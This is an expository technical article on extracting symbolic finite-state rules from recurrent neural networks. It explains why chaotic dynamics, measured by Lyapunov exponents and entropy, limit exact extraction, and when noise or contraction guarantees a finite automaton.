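# Extracting approximate symbolic rules from chaotic learned dynamical systems

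## Recurrent networks, finite automata and chaos

Rule extraction from recurrent neural networks restates what a trained network does as a set of symbolic rules, most often a finite-state machine. A recurrent neural network processes a sequence one item at a time and carries a vector of real numbers, its network state, from each step to the next. A finite-state machine also processes a sequence item by item, but it has only a short list of states and a table of moves between them, which a person can read and a program can check line by line. Work on rule extraction began around 1990, after several groups trained small networks on strings from simple artificial languages and found that the network states fell into clusters. These clusters often corresponded to the states of the machine that had generated the strings.

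Rules are harder to extract from chaotic networks. The dynamics are fully deterministic, but two states that start almost equal soon behave differently. A finite automaton represents a whole region of network states as one state, so the extracted rules can usually match the network only approximately, or only for a while.

Jacobsson's doctoral thesis, *Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2006), which includes a survey of the early methods, sorts the reasons for extracting rules into four: to explain the network, to verify it against a requirement before anyone relies on it in a safety-critical setting, to find its errors and improve the design, and to get a model of the task, with the network only as a means. Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) have the last aim in *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*. They train small recurrent networks to inflect words and then extract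 a transducer, a finite-state machine that turns an input string into an output string, because transducers take less computation to run. On Tajik their transducer got 93.8 per cent of unseen words right, the same as one that linguistics students had written by hand. On Tagalog it got 38 per cent right, while the handwritten one got 78 per cent. *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks* (2025) is closer to verification. Its automaton overapproximates the network's traces (its recorded runs), so a behaviour that the automaton rules out cannot occur in those traces.

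Rules extracted to explain or verify a network need fidelity, which means they agree with the network even where it is wrong. If the rules are meant to model the task instead, they need accuracy, which is agreement with the task itself.

### Three kinds of machine

For the purposes of extraction a recurrent network amounts to two functions:

h(t) = f(h(t−1), u(t)) and y(t) = g(h(t)).

Here u(t) is the input at step t, h(t) the network state, y(t) the output and f the state map. In the simplest common design, the Elman network, f multiplies the old state and the new input by matrices of learned weights, adds the results and applies a nonlinear function to each component. Jacobsson points out that extraction methods hardly depend on these details or on whether the network learned anything. They need to observe h and know the input at each step.

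A deterministic finite automaton (DFA) has the same form, except that its state comes from a finite list. The standard two-state example keeps track of parity, that is, whether the number of 1s so far is even or odd. The automaton starts in the state "even". An input of 1 switches it to the other state and an input of 0 leaves it where it is. Forcada (2002), in *Neural Networks*, a draft textbook on networks and automata, works through a version that writes E or O after every symbol, and the input 11100101 gives OEOOOEEO. (Strictly, a DFA only accepts or rejects a whole string. A machine that writes an output at every step is a Mealy or a Moore machine, depending on whether the output belongs to the transition or to the state.)

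Networks can learn this task too. Van Rossem and Saxe (2025), in *Algorithm Development in Neural Networks*, trained a network with 100 recurrent units on all binary strings of up to ten symbols, and its error fell to zero even on strings of 10,000 symbols. But the network's state is a point in a 100-dimensional space, and its weights have no labels marking which states mean "odd".

A stochastic machine's transitions are random. For example, a machine might have two states, A and B. From A it emits 0 with probability ½ and stays in A, or emits 1 with probability ½ and goes to B. From B it always emits 0 and returns to A. Its output is random but never contains two 1s in a row. This machine takes no input, but other stochastic machines do, with a separate set of probabilities for each input symbol. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *A Comparative Study of Rule Extraction for Recurrent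 Neural Networks*, note that replacing a DFA's fixed transitions with stochastic ones gives a probabilistic automaton or a hidden Markov model.

### When two states are the same

Automata theory has an exact test for whether two states can be treated as one. They are equivalent if every finite string of inputs produces the same outputs from either state, regardless of how the machine reached it.

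Suppose we write the parity automaton with three states: "odd", "even, and the last symbol was 0", and "even, and the last symbol was 1". Both even states output E. An input of 1 takes either of them to "odd", and an input of 0 takes either to "even, and the last symbol was 0". No future input can distinguish them, so they are equivalent, and merging them restores the two-state automaton. In a machine with n states, strings of fewer than n symbols are enough to determine whether any two states are equivalent. In a stochastic machine, two states are equivalent if they give every future word the same probability.

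A network offers no comparable bound, because its possible states form a continuum. But if two input histories leave the network with exactly the same activation vector, f and g will treat them identically from then on. Van Rossem and Saxe used this to extract an automaton at each stage of training on the parity task. At first the automaton grew into a tree, with a separate state for every input history. Around the time the training error reached zero, states began to merge until the automaton was finite, and from then on the network was right on strings of any length. All 103,460 pairs of histories that merged agreed on every possible future output. They explain this by continuity, arguing that training can pull two nearby activation vectors together without raising the error only if the targets agree for every continuation. Short histories often failed to merge even when they could have,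 which left the automaton with redundant states.

### The extraction recipe

Activation vectors are rarely identical, so most extraction methods treat nearby ones as the same. Jacobsson found that nearly all of these methods share one four-step procedure.

The extractor first divides the network's state space into regions, each of which becomes a machine state. Lee Giles and colleagues introduced the earliest method in 1991, and it was long the most widely used. They divided the range of each unit into q equal intervals, which gives a grid of qᴺ cells for N units. For 100 units and q = 2 that is more than 10³⁰ cells, although a network visits only a tiny fraction of them. Clustering methods avoid this exponential growth by grouping only the network states that occur. The most common, k-means, places k centres among the recorded states and assigns each state to the nearest. Others have used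 hierarchical clustering and self-organising maps, in which a linked set of prototype points adapts to the data.

The next step is to find the transitions between regions, by search or by sampling. A search starts from the network's initial state, feeds in every possible symbol and records the region each one leads to, then repeats this from every new region until it finds no more. This gives a complete table, but the computation grows with the number of symbols, and much of it may go to transitions that never occur in use. Sampling runs the network on data and records only the transitions that occur, so its table can have gaps.

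The third step is to build the machine from the recorded transitions, which is where the approximation begins to show. Two network states in the same region may go to different regions on the same input, so the table can look nondeterministic even though the network is deterministic. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks*, describe how too few clusters produce this effect. When two clusters with different successors are merged, the resulting cluster has two successors for one symbol. Kolen, in the 1990s, took such effects as grounds for doubting rule extraction as a whole. Sampling exposes these conflicts. The grid search of Giles and colleagues avoids them only because it follows the first network state to land in each cell and ignores later arrivals. A deterministic result from that procedure is therefore no evidence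 that states in the same cell behave alike.

Wang and colleagues resolve a conflict by keeping the most frequent transition and discarding the rest. Ginn and colleagues first try to split the region by fitting a classifier that separates network states with different successors, and they discard only very rare transitions. A third option is to keep all the transitions with their frequencies, which produces a stochastic machine.

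Finally, the extractor merges equivalent states. For a deterministic machine, the standard procedure groups states by output, then repeatedly splits any group whose members go to different groups on the same symbol, until no more splits are possible. The result is the smallest deterministic machine with the same behaviour as the unmerged one. Because this step is exact, any differences in behaviour between the machine and the network come from the earlier steps and remain after minimisation.

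A few methods infer an automaton from the network's inputs and outputs alone. They do not require dividing the state space into regions, but the number of strings they need grows quickly with the size of the alphabet.

### Chaos and the Lyapunov exponent

If the state map f shrinks the distances between states, a small region stays small and its members go on behaving alike. Ginn and colleagues rely on this when they penalise, during training, the largest factor by which the weight matrices can stretch a vector. They hope the network will settle into something close to a finite set of states. Chaos occurs when stretching outweighs shrinking but the motion stays bounded.

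The simplest example is the logistic map, which replaces a number x between 0 and 1 with a·x·(1−x), where a is a fixed parameter between 0 and 4. It is a state map with a single real-valued component and no input. At a = 2.5, nearly every orbit (the sequence of values from a given start) settles at 0.6, and the remaining error eventually halves at each step. At a = 3.2, the orbit eventually alternates between about 0.513 and 0.799. At a = 4, it typically never settles or repeats. The table follows two orbits at a = 4 that start 0.001 apart. Its last two columns show whether each value is left (L) or right (R) of 0.5.

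| Step | Start 0.300 | Start 0.301 | Gap | Code, first orbit | Code, second orbit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.301 | 0.001 | L | L |
| 1 | 0.840 | 0.842 | 0.002 | R | R |
| 2 | 0.538 | 0.533 | 0.004 | R | R |
| 3 | 0.994 | 0.996 | 0.001 | R | R |
| 4 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.005 | L | L |
| 5 | 0.088 | 0.069 | 0.019 | L | L |
| 6 | 0.321 | 0.258 | 0.063 | L | L |
| 7 | 0.872 | 0.765 | 0.107 | R | R |
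| 8 | 0.448 | 0.719 | 0.271 | L | R |
| 9 | 0.989 | 0.808 | 0.181 | R | R |
| 10 | 0.043 | 0.620 | 0.577 | L | R |

The gap does not grow evenly. One step multiplies a small gap by roughly the size of the map's slope, |a·(1−2x)|, which at a = 4 is close to 4 near the ends of the interval and close to 0 near the middle. This is why the gap shrank at step 3, just after both orbits had passed near 0.5. The Lyapunov exponent averages these factors along an orbit:

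λ = the limit, as n grows, of (1/n) · [ln|f′(x₀)| + ln|f′(x₁)| + … + ln|f′(xₙ₋₁)|],

where f′ is the slope. A small gap then behaves on average like its starting size times e to the power λn, until it is no longer small. At a = 2.5 the exponent is −ln 2, or about −0.69. At a = 4 it is +ln 2 for almost every starting point. (A map with several components has several exponents, and the largest decides whether the motion is chaotic.)

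A change of variable shows where the ln 2 comes from. Let x = sin²(πθ/2), with θ between 0 and 1. The logistic map at a = 4 then sends θ to 2θ if θ is at most ½ and to 2−2θ otherwise. The slope is 2 or −2 everywhere, so each step doubles the gap between two values of θ on the same side of ½. The second branch folds the doubled interval back onto itself and keeps the orbit bounded. Eight doublings of 0.001 would give 0.256, and the gap at step 8 in the table is 0.271.

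A positive Lyapunov exponent does not by itself make a map chaotic. The map that doubles x on the whole number line also has exponent ln 2, but its nonzero orbits go to infinity, so it is not considered chaotic. A chaotic map can also have orbits that do not wander. In the logistic map at a = 4, the point 0.75 maps to itself, though nearby points move away from it.

### Words and entropy

The last two columns of the table illustrate a partition, which divides the state space into regions and assigns each a symbol. The partition turns an orbit into a string of symbols, and a word is any finite run of consecutive symbols in that string. The first orbit gives LRRRLLLRLRL, which contains all eight possible three-symbol words. The second orbit's string matches it for eight symbols and then differs. A finite-state machine extracted from a chaotic system works with such words, and two quantities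 describe how varied they are.

The entropy rate measures how unpredictable the next symbol is given all the earlier ones. Let p(w) be the probability of the word w, and let H(n) be the sum of −p(w)·log₂ p(w) over all words of length n. The entropy rate is the limit of H(n+1) − H(n) as n grows, in bits per symbol. It is 0 for a periodic sequence and 1 for a sequence of fair coin flips.

Topological entropy measures how fast the number of possible sequences grows with their length, regardless of their probabilities. For a symbol sequence, it is the limit of (1/n)·log₂ N(n), where N(n) is the number of words of length n that can occur. For the dynamical system itself, N(n) is the number of n-step orbits that an observer with fixed precision could tell apart, and the definition then lets the precision become arbitrarily fine. The word count can be lower than the orbit count if the partition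 gives the same symbols to different orbits.

The stochastic machine with states A and B has a higher topological entropy than entropy rate. It can produce 2 words of length one, 3 of length two, 5 of length three and 8 of length four, each count being the sum of the previous two. The ratio between successive counts approaches 1.618, so the topological entropy is log₂ 1.618, or about 0.694 bits per symbol. The machine spends two thirds of its time in A, where the next symbol carries one bit, and a third in B, where the next symbol is certain, so its entropy rate is about 0.667 bits per symbol. A machine's entropy rate never exceeds its topological entropy, and equals it only if the machine spreads its probability over the possible words as evenly as the rules allow.

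For the logistic map at a = 4 with the left/right code, both entropies are exactly 1 bit per symbol. Every word of length n corresponds to an interval of starting values of θ with length 1/2ⁿ, and a typical orbit visits equal intervals of θ equally often, so all 2ⁿ words occur, and with equal probability. The entropies also equal the Lyapunov exponent, which is ln 2 in natural units, or one bit. Each step doubles the gap between neighbouring orbits, so each new symbol depends on one more binary digit of the starting value of θ.

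## Why a finite deterministic automaton cannot follow a chaotic network

An extracted machine treats all network states in a region as a single state, which is exact only if those states are equivalent. Kolen (1993), in *Fool's Gold*, objected that extraction methods ignore this condition and group network states by their position in state space. In a chaotic network, position predicts future behaviour for only a limited number of steps.

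### Regions that split

Kolen's argument starts from a small region of positive size on the attractor, the set of states that the network settles onto. Chaos spreads the states in this region across the whole attractor. The extractor has divided the same space into fixed regions, so these states end up in several of them even if they all receive the same inputs. The extracted machine then has a state with more than one possible future, which makes it look nondeterministic. Choosing a smaller starting region delays the split but does not prevent it.

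The logistic map at a = 4 shows how little it helps to refine the regions. With two regions, L and R, a value in L can go to either. For example, 0.1 goes to 0.36, in L, and 0.3 goes to 0.84, in R. If we divide each region again according to the symbol that comes next, each new region determines that symbol but not the one after it.

| Region (present symbol, next symbol) | Values of x | Possible next regions |
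|---|---|---|
| LL | 0 to 0.146 | LL, LR |
| LR | 0.146 to 0.5 | RL, RR |
| RR | 0.5 to 0.854 | RL, RR |
| RL | 0.854 to 1 | LL, LR |

Every region still has two successors, and the same is true with eight regions or 1,024. Each refinement determines one more future symbol but not the one after it.

We can turn Kolen's argument into a proof for this map by using the variable θ, in which each step doubles distances. Any interval of θ, however short, contains a smaller one from k/2ⁿ to (k+1)/2ⁿ for some whole numbers k and n. After n steps this smaller interval covers the whole range from 0 to 1, so its points produce both symbols. In fact, no two different values are equivalent. As long as two orbits produce the same symbols, they lie on the same side of ½ and each step doubles the gap between them. Two points on the same side of ½ can't be more than ½ apart, so the symbols eventually differ.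 Every value of x is therefore a separate state under the left/right code, and an exact machine for all starting values would need infinitely many states.

Kolen demonstrated the effect on a network with three recurrent units and no input. Each step multiplies the state by a fixed weight matrix, adds a constant to each component and applies the tanh function, which squeezes every value into the range from −1 to 1. The output is A if the first unit is below zero and B otherwise. Kolen started the network from 1,000 points inside a ball of radius 0.01, all with output A. After one step, the points had moved together to another corner of the state space, where they all gave B, and the ball had stretched along one direction. At step 7 the points gave both outputs for the first time. By step 10 they no longer formed a ball, but they all gave A again. At step 17 they were spreading along a two-dimensional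 sheet and gave both outputs, and by step 50 they extended across the whole attractor. The largest distance between any two points grew exponentially and then levelled off.

The points agree at step 10 even though they disagreed at step 7 and disagree again later, so comparing present outputs is a poor test of equivalence. Kolen describes no training for this network, so the example proves only that three units are enough for the problem to arise, not how often training produces such a network. He also makes an exception for engineers who want a finite-state machine and will discard the network once they have one, since the network's own dynamics may not matter to them.

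An observer who sees only the symbols may also be unable to tell which kind of machine produced them. Kolen thought it "probably intractable" in general to distinguish a nondeterministic system with few states from a deterministic one with many. The left/right code at a = 4 is an extreme case, because its words have the same probabilities as those of a fair coin. Kolen and Pollack (1993), in *Apparent Computational Complexity in Physical Systems*, note that a stochastic machine needs only one state to generate a completely random sequence of two symbols. Such a machine would match all the word frequencies of the logistic map, but it would predict each next symbol no better than chance. Having finitely many states becomes a problem for a deterministic machine because it has to produce a particular sequence.

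### A machine without input must repeat

A DFA with N states that takes no input and writes a symbol at every step must visit at least one state twice between step 0 and step N, because it occupies a state N + 1 times. Since the present state alone determines the next one, the machine then repeats the same cycle forever, and its output becomes periodic within N steps.

The logistic map's orbit from 0.3 never does this. We can see it by writing the exact values as fractions in lowest terms:

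3/10, 21/25, 336/625, 388,416/390,625, …

From the second fraction on, each denominator is the square of the one before, because the numerators never contain a factor of 5 that could cancel. All the values are therefore different. If the symbols repeated every p steps from step t on, the values at steps t and t + p would be followed by the same symbols forever. Two different values never are, so the symbols can't settle into a cycle. No DFA without input can therefore produce this symbol sequence, whatever its number of states.

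The second half of the proof requires a code that eventually gives different symbols to any two different states, and an orbit that never reaches a cycle. At a = 4 the orbit from 0.25 goes to 0.75 and stays there, so a finite machine can follow it. The only rational starting values that lead to a cycle are 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. Infinitely many irrational values also do, but a starting value drawn at random from the interval leads to a cycle with probability zero.

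### The cost of a finite horizon

A finite machine can still predict correctly for a limited number of steps. Suppose it must predict the next n symbols of the logistic map at a = 4 from any starting value, and we first put it in the state that matches that value. Without input, each state leads to one fixed string of outputs. All 2ⁿ strings of length n occur under the left/right code, so the machine needs at least 2ⁿ starting states.

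This number of states is also enough. Let each state be a word of length n. At every step the machine outputs the first symbol of its word, removes it from the word and adds an L to the end. It gets the first n symbols right and then outputs L forever. Each later symbol of a typical orbit is as likely to be R as L, so the machine gets on average one more symbol right before its first error (½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1).

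Ten symbols therefore require 1,024 states, twenty require 1,048,576, and a hundred require about 10³⁰. Each additional symbol doubles the number of states. For other maps and codes, the number of states grows with the number of possible words, at the rate given by the topological entropy.

These figures apply to a machine that must work from every starting value. A machine for a single known orbit needs only n states to reproduce n symbols, one for each step, but it merely replays stored symbols.

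The Lyapunov exponent gives a similar estimate without counting words. An initial error ε in the network state, growing at the average rate λ, reaches the size of the whole range, taken as 1, when

n ≈ ln(1/ε)/λ.

For an error of one millionth, ln(1/ε) is 13.8. Dividing by λ = ln 2 gives about 20 useful steps, which agrees with the state count, since 2²⁰ is about a million. Weaker chaos allows a longer horizon, so with λ = 0.1 the same error would give about 138 steps.

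*How Far Can We Trust Chaos* (2025) reports that Oteo and Ros, in a statistical study of rounding errors, found the same linear relation for the logistic map, with about 3.3 useful steps for each decimal digit of precision. The formula gives ln 10/ln 2, or 3.32. Exact arithmetic removes the rounding error but soon becomes impossible to carry out, because the number of decimal places doubles at every step. The orbit from 0.3 continues 0.84, 0.5376, 0.99434496, and by step 30 it has more than a billion decimal places. The paper also quotes Saito and Ito's estimate that even the most powerful computers can generate only the first few tens of steps of a true orbit.

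The formula describes an average, so a machine can fail sooner. For the orbits starting at 0.300 and 0.301, the formula gives about 10 steps, but their symbols already differ at step 8. When an orbit passes close to the boundary between two symbols, a small error can put it on the wrong side. In Kolen's network, the ball of points crossed the boundary at step 7, long before it had spread over the attractor.

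### Chaos that the output never reads

So far the output has depended on the chaotic variable, but it need not. For example, a network that computes parity exactly can be combined with Kolen's three units, with all weights between the two parts set to zero and only the parity part determining the output. The combined network is chaotic, and almost any two nearby states separate. But two states with the same parity give the same outputs for every future input, regardless of the state of the three extra units, so the network still behaves like a two-state automaton.

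An extractor that clusters the activations of all the units may at first find dozens of regions with apparently random moves between them. The two-state machine can still be recovered as long as no region mixes even states with odd ones. Every possible successor of an "even" region on an input of 1 is then an "odd" region, and merging the equivalent regions gives back the two states.

The output can also fail to show chaos in a variable it depends on. At a = 3.6 the logistic map is chaotic, but after a while its orbit alternates between two separate bands, about 0.32 to 0.60 and about 0.79 to 0.90. If the output records only whether x is above or below 0.7, it alternates strictly between two symbols, and a two-state machine can predict it forever. This output fails the condition in the repetition proof because it never distinguishes two values in the same band.

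A positive Lyapunov exponent is therefore not enough to rule out an exact automaton. For a network without input, positive topological entropy in the output sequence is enough, since a DFA without input produces only eventually periodic sequences, and these have zero entropy. The converse fails. A point that moves round a circle by an irrational fraction of a turn at each step isn't chaotic, and its left/right symbols have zero entropy, yet they never become periodic. (Kolen and Pollack used a rotating point to show how the choice of symbols changes the kind of rules an observer finds.)

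### Networks on a computer

An obvious objection is that a network on a computer has only finitely many states. A single-precision number takes up 32 bits, which *Giga-Periodic Orbits for Weakly Coupled Tent and Logistic Discretized Maps* (2007) lists as one for the sign, eight for the exponent and 23 for the fraction. A network with three units stored this way has at most 2⁹⁶ states, or about 8 × 10²⁸. Strictly speaking, it is a finite automaton, and without input it must eventually repeat. *Increasing Average Period Lengths by Switching of Robust Chaos Maps* (2008) makes the same point about every chaotic map without input that runs on a digital computer.

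With very low precision we can watch it happen. Rounded to two decimal places at each step, the logistic map's orbit from 0.30 is

0.30, 0.84, 0.54, 0.99, 0.04, 0.15, 0.51, 1.00, 0.00, 0.00, …

and it stays at zero. Its first six symbols are correct and the seventh is wrong. Higher precision usually postpones the repetition a great deal. In *Periodicity of chaotic trajectories in realizations of finite computer precisions*, one rounded orbit of the same map runs for 15 steps before it enters a cycle of 103. In double precision, which uses 64 bits, the most common cycle at a = 4 has 5,638,349 steps, according to the earlier work that *Double Precision Computation of the Logistic Map Depends on Computational Modes* (2013) reviews.

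Some orbits end in much shorter cycles. *Global Orbit Patterns for One Dimensional Dynamical Systems* (2009) describes a double-precision test by Lanford on the same map in a different variable. Of 1,000 random starting points, 890 ended at a fixed point, 108 in a cycle of 3,490,273 steps, and two in a cycle of 1,107,319 steps. Typical orbits of the exact map never reach a fixed point or a cycle.

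The finite-precision reply is correct, but it helps little with rule extraction. The first difficulty is the automaton's size. *Numerical methods for Chaotic ODE* (2025) reports that the longest cycle, and the longest run before a cycle begins, grow as the square root of the number of available floating-point numbers. If a three-unit network followed the same pattern, its longest cycle would have about 2⁴⁸ steps, or almost 300 trillion. Nobody could read an automaton that large, and extracting it would amount to copying out the network's arithmetic.

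The other difficulty is that the cycles depend on the computer's arithmetic as well as on the map. *Double Precision Computation of the Logistic Map Depends on Computational Modes* found that their lengths and frequencies change with the processor's calculation mode and with how the programmer writes the formula, even when the versions are algebraically equal. Wagner had earlier found that the most common cycle length was 5,638,349 on three types of machine but 86,058,417 on VAX computers. An exact automaton for one of these orbits would describe how a particular processor rounds numbers, and it could be wrong for the same network on another processor.

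Wiles, Blair and Bodén, in *Representation Beyond Finite States*, compare this with ordinary computers. A computer with four gigabytes of memory is also a finite-state machine, but it has so many states that they find it more useful to treat it as a Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory, and to remember that it will fail on inputs that are too large. Jacobsson views extraction more favourably. He argues that real tasks have finite domains, so a finite-state description always exists in principle, even if it is not the shortest one. He would rather ask how well the extracted machine approximates the network. For a chaotic network, the count of 2ⁿ limits that approximation, since a machine small enough to read can follow the symbols exactly for only a few steps.

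### Networks with input

The repetition proof doesn't carry over to networks with input, because the two-state parity automaton can produce an output that never repeats if its input never repeats. The Myhill–Nerode theorem, a standard result in automata theory, states that a finite automaton can reproduce a network's behaviour exactly if and only if the network's input histories have finitely many different futures. *Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Tiňo, Horne and colleagues, 1995) likewise groups the uncountably many states of an input-driven network by their futures.

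The number of different futures can be infinite without any chaos. Wiles, Blair and Bodén discuss the language of strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. Three a's must be followed by three b's, and four by four, so a machine needs a separate state for each number of a's. A DFA with 22 states can accept all such strings with up to ten a's and reject everything else, but no DFA can handle every length. Wiles, Blair and Bodén show that recurrent networks can learn to predict such strings and generalise to longer ones. They compare the mechanism to winding up a spring in one dimension and unwinding it in another.

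A small automaton can sometimes follow a chaotic system. Suppose the logistic map at a = 4 has two inputs, one that advances it a step and one that resets it to 0.3, and outputs the left/right symbol. Histories with different numbers of steps since the last reset lead to different values of x and therefore different futures, so an exact machine needs infinitely many states if the number of steps is unlimited. But if the map starts at 0.3 and a reset always comes after at most 50 steps, 51 states are enough, one for each value the orbit can reach. Predicting 50 symbols from an arbitrary starting value would take 2⁵⁰ states, or about 10¹⁵. The map and its Lyapunov exponent are the same in both cases, and the difference in the number of states comes from the number of histories.

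Inputs can make that number grow quickly. If each input nudges x up or down instead of resetting it, there are 2ⁿ histories after n inputs. Chaos amplifies the differences between them, so most are likely to have different futures, and the machine may need a separate state for nearly all of them.

When the inputs shrink distances between states instead, old differences fade and the most recent inputs largely determine the network's state. The states then form clusters even if the network has learned nothing. Kolen (1994), in *The Origin of Clusters in Recurrent Neural Network State Space*, gave a two-unit network random weights and fed it strings from the Reber grammar, a small artificial language. The network's states clustered by the last two symbols, which in this grammar also determine the state of the machine that generates the strings, so the clusters matched the grammar before any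 training. Clusters that match the states of an automaton are weak evidence that a network has learned it.

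## When an exact automaton can be extracted, and how to tell

Clusters can appear before training, so better evidence for an automaton is that the network keeps giving the right outputs when small errors disturb its state at every step. Casey (1996), in *The Dynamics of Discrete-Time Computation*, proved that such a network must organise its state space like the smallest DFA for the task.

### Tasks that survive noise

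Under Casey's theorem, each machine state has its own region of network states. The regions are closed, have positive size and do not overlap. *DTRNN based on sigmoid units* (DTRNN stands for discrete-time recurrent neural network), a section of Forcada's textbook, uses this to define when a network behaves as a finite-state machine. The main condition is that a given input symbol takes every point in one state's region into the next state's region. The regions need not fill the whole state space.

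Noise forces this arrangement. Suppose that noise can shift each component of the network state by any amount up to ε, at the start and after every step, and that the outputs are still always right. For each machine state, consider the region of network states that the noisy network can reach on input strings leading to that machine state. No two of these regions can share a point, because some further input requires different outputs from the two machine states, and from a shared point the network could give only one of them. Each region is also at least as large as the noise, since noise can move each component of the network state anywhere within ε of where it would otherwise have been.

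The minimum size limits the number of regions. Each region contains a box with sides of at least ε, and if N units range from −1 to 1, at most (2/ε)ᴺ such boxes fit into the space. Two units with noise of 0.1 allow at most 400 machine states. With three units and noise of 10⁻⁷, which is closer to rounding error, the limit is 8 × 10²¹, so the argument guarantees that the automaton is finite, but it may be too large to read.

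Casey also concluded that noisy networks can recognise only regular languages, the sets of strings that some DFA recognises, but his first proof failed. Maass and Orponen pointed out in *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations* that it assumed a closed, bounded space can hold only finitely many separate sets of positive size. This is false, since infinitely many separate intervals (1/3 to 1/2, 1/5 to 1/4, 1/7 to 1/6 and so on) fit between 0 and 1. Casey (1998) gave a new proof in *Correction to Proof That Recurrent Neural Networks Can Robustly Recognize Only Regular Languages*.

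A chaotic network can meet Casey's conditions if the chaos stays inside the regions. The logistic map at a = 3.6 alternates between two widely separated bands, and small noise does not disturb the alternation. At a = 4 with the left/right code, even the smallest noise grows until it changes the symbols.

In principle, the grid method can recover the automaton of any network that meets the theorem's conditions. Tiňo and colleagues note that, in Casey's setting, finitely many equal cells are always enough to keep the regions apart. But the theorem does not give the cell size, and it assumes that the network is right on strings of every length, which no finite test can establish. Tiňo and colleagues also studied networks that handle short strings correctly but fail on long ones. In these networks, a region may at first act as a machine state that some symbol leaves unchanged, then gradually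 lose that role as the symbol repeats. Extraction can sometimes still recover the correct automaton from such a network, in which case the automaton has perfect accuracy on the task but poor fidelity to the network on long strings.

### Noise without a limit

Casey assumes that noise can move a state only a limited distance, and he requires the output always to be right. Gaussian noise has no such limit, so it makes perfect reliability impossible. Maass and Orponen therefore require only that the network answers correctly with probability at least ½ + ρ, for some fixed ρ > 0. They also assume that the state space is bounded and that the noise density varies smoothly, by the same standard for every state the network would have reached without noise, though the density may jump at the borders between finitely many parts of the space. Under these conditions the network can recognise only regular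 languages, even with unlimited running time and arbitrary real-valued weights.

Their proof works with probability distributions over network states. Roughly speaking, the noise makes these distributions smooth, and only finitely many smooth distributions on a bounded space can all differ from one another by more than a fixed amount. Two input histories that require different answers must lead to distributions that differ by that much, so the network can distinguish only finitely many kinds of history. Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann (2003), in *On probabilistic analog automata*, later reached the same limit under what they call very mild conditions.

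Whether noisy networks can recognise every regular language depends on the noise. Maass and Orponen show that for each regular language there is a network that recognises it without error, provided the noise stays below some small bound. Maass and Sontag found that no network with Gaussian noise can recognise even the set of strings that begin with 0. Gaussian noise can cause a large jump at any step, so on long enough strings the network gradually loses information about the first symbol.

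### When old inputs fade

In some networks the size of the automaton can be worked out in advance. Suppose that every input symbol brings any two network states closer together by at least a factor c, with c below 1:

‖f(h, u) − f(h′, u)‖ ≤ c·‖h − h′‖.

If two input histories end in the same n symbols, the two network states are at most D apart before those symbols, where D is the diameter of the state space. Each shared symbol multiplies the distance by at most c, so afterwards it is at most cⁿ·D. Tiňo, Hammer and Bodén derive this bound in *Markovian bias of neural-based architectures with feedback connections* and conclude that a machine that remembers only the latest inputs can approximate the network to any chosen precision.

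For c = 0.5, D = 2 and a tolerance of 0.01, we need 2 × 0.5ⁿ ≤ 0.01. Seven symbols leave a distance of up to 0.0156 and eight leave at most 0.0078, so the window is 8. With binary input there are 2⁸ = 256 possible windows, and the machine needs at most 256 states. On each new symbol it drops the oldest one and adds the new one. (To cover the first seven steps as well, it needs up to 255 more states, one for each shorter string.)

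The error does not build up over time, because the same bound applies at every step. If the network state never comes within 0.01 of a boundary between two outputs, the machine gives exactly the network's outputs, however long the input. But weak contraction makes the machine much larger. With c = 0.9, the window is 51 symbols, which gives about 2 × 10¹⁵ possible states, although many may be equivalent or never occur.

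Hammer and Tiňo (2003), in *Recurrent Neural Networks with Small Weights Implement Definite Memory Machines*, prove the general result. A definite memory machine is one whose output depends only on a fixed number of recent inputs. They also prove that contracting networks with a fixed c can be learned from a number of training examples that does not depend on the distribution of inputs. General recurrent networks with unlimited precision lack this property.

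A sufficient condition for contraction is easy to check in an Elman network with tanh units. The slope of tanh never exceeds 1, so c is at most the largest factor by which the recurrent weight matrix can stretch a vector, and the network contracts if that factor is below 1. Training usually starts from small weights, so most networks contract at first.

Contraction is not necessary for an exact automaton, and it excludes some simple ones. Parity requires different outputs for a 1 followed by many 0s and for a string of 0s alone, but in a contracting network each further 0 brings the states produced by these two strings closer. In exact arithmetic, a network could still compute parity by multiplying its state by −½ on a 1 and by ½ on a 0, then reading parity from the sign. But the state shrinks towards zero, where even slight noise can change the sign. To compute parity reliably, a network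 needs two regions of states that stay apart however many 0s arrive.

### Estimating the Lyapunov exponent

A network that stretches some differences between states may still shrink differences on average over the inputs it usually receives. The largest Lyapunov exponent measures the average rate at which they grow or shrink, and we can estimate it as follows.

1. Run the network on typical inputs and discard the first few hundred steps, so that it settles into its usual behaviour.
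2. Choose a random vector v of length 1, which represents the direction of a tiny difference between two network states.
3. At each step, compute the Jacobian, the matrix of rates at which each component of the new state changes with each component of the old one. In an Elman network with tanh units, this is the recurrent weight matrix with row i multiplied by 1 − hᵢ², where hᵢ is the new activation of unit i.
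4. Multiply v by the Jacobian, record the natural logarithm of its new length, and rescale it to length 1.
5. Average the recorded logarithms over many steps.

Both imagined states receive the same inputs, so the estimate reflects only differences in the network's internal state. The rescaling prevents overflow, and repeated multiplication turns almost any starting vector towards the fastest-growing direction. Repeating the procedure with other inputs and starting states shows whether the average has settled.

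Short runs give unreliable estimates of the Lyapunov exponent. For the logistic map, the Jacobian is the slope. Along the orbit from 0.3 at a = 4, the average logarithm of the slope's absolute value is 0.09 after three steps and 0.61 after ten, compared with a long-run value of 0.69 for typical orbits.

Even a reliable estimate of the Lyapunov exponent can be misleading about whether an exact automaton can be extracted. The estimate may be positive because of units that don't affect the output, as when a parity network is combined with Kolen's three chaotic units. A negative estimate shows only that very small differences between states shrink on the inputs tested. The regions used for extraction have a definite size, so two states in the same region may be far enough apart to move further apart. Small differences may also grow on other inputs, which matters if the aim is to verify the network.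 A network that isn't chaotic may still have no equivalent finite automaton, since one that counts a's and b's needs ever more states.

### Does the machine keep growing?

Blair and Pollack (1995), in *Analysis of Dynamical Recognizers*, test for a finite automaton more directly. They divide the set of states the network can reach into two regions, accept and reject. They then keep splitting any region whose points go to different regions on the same symbol, as in minimising a DFA. At every stage they build a machine with a transition wherever some point in one region moves into another.

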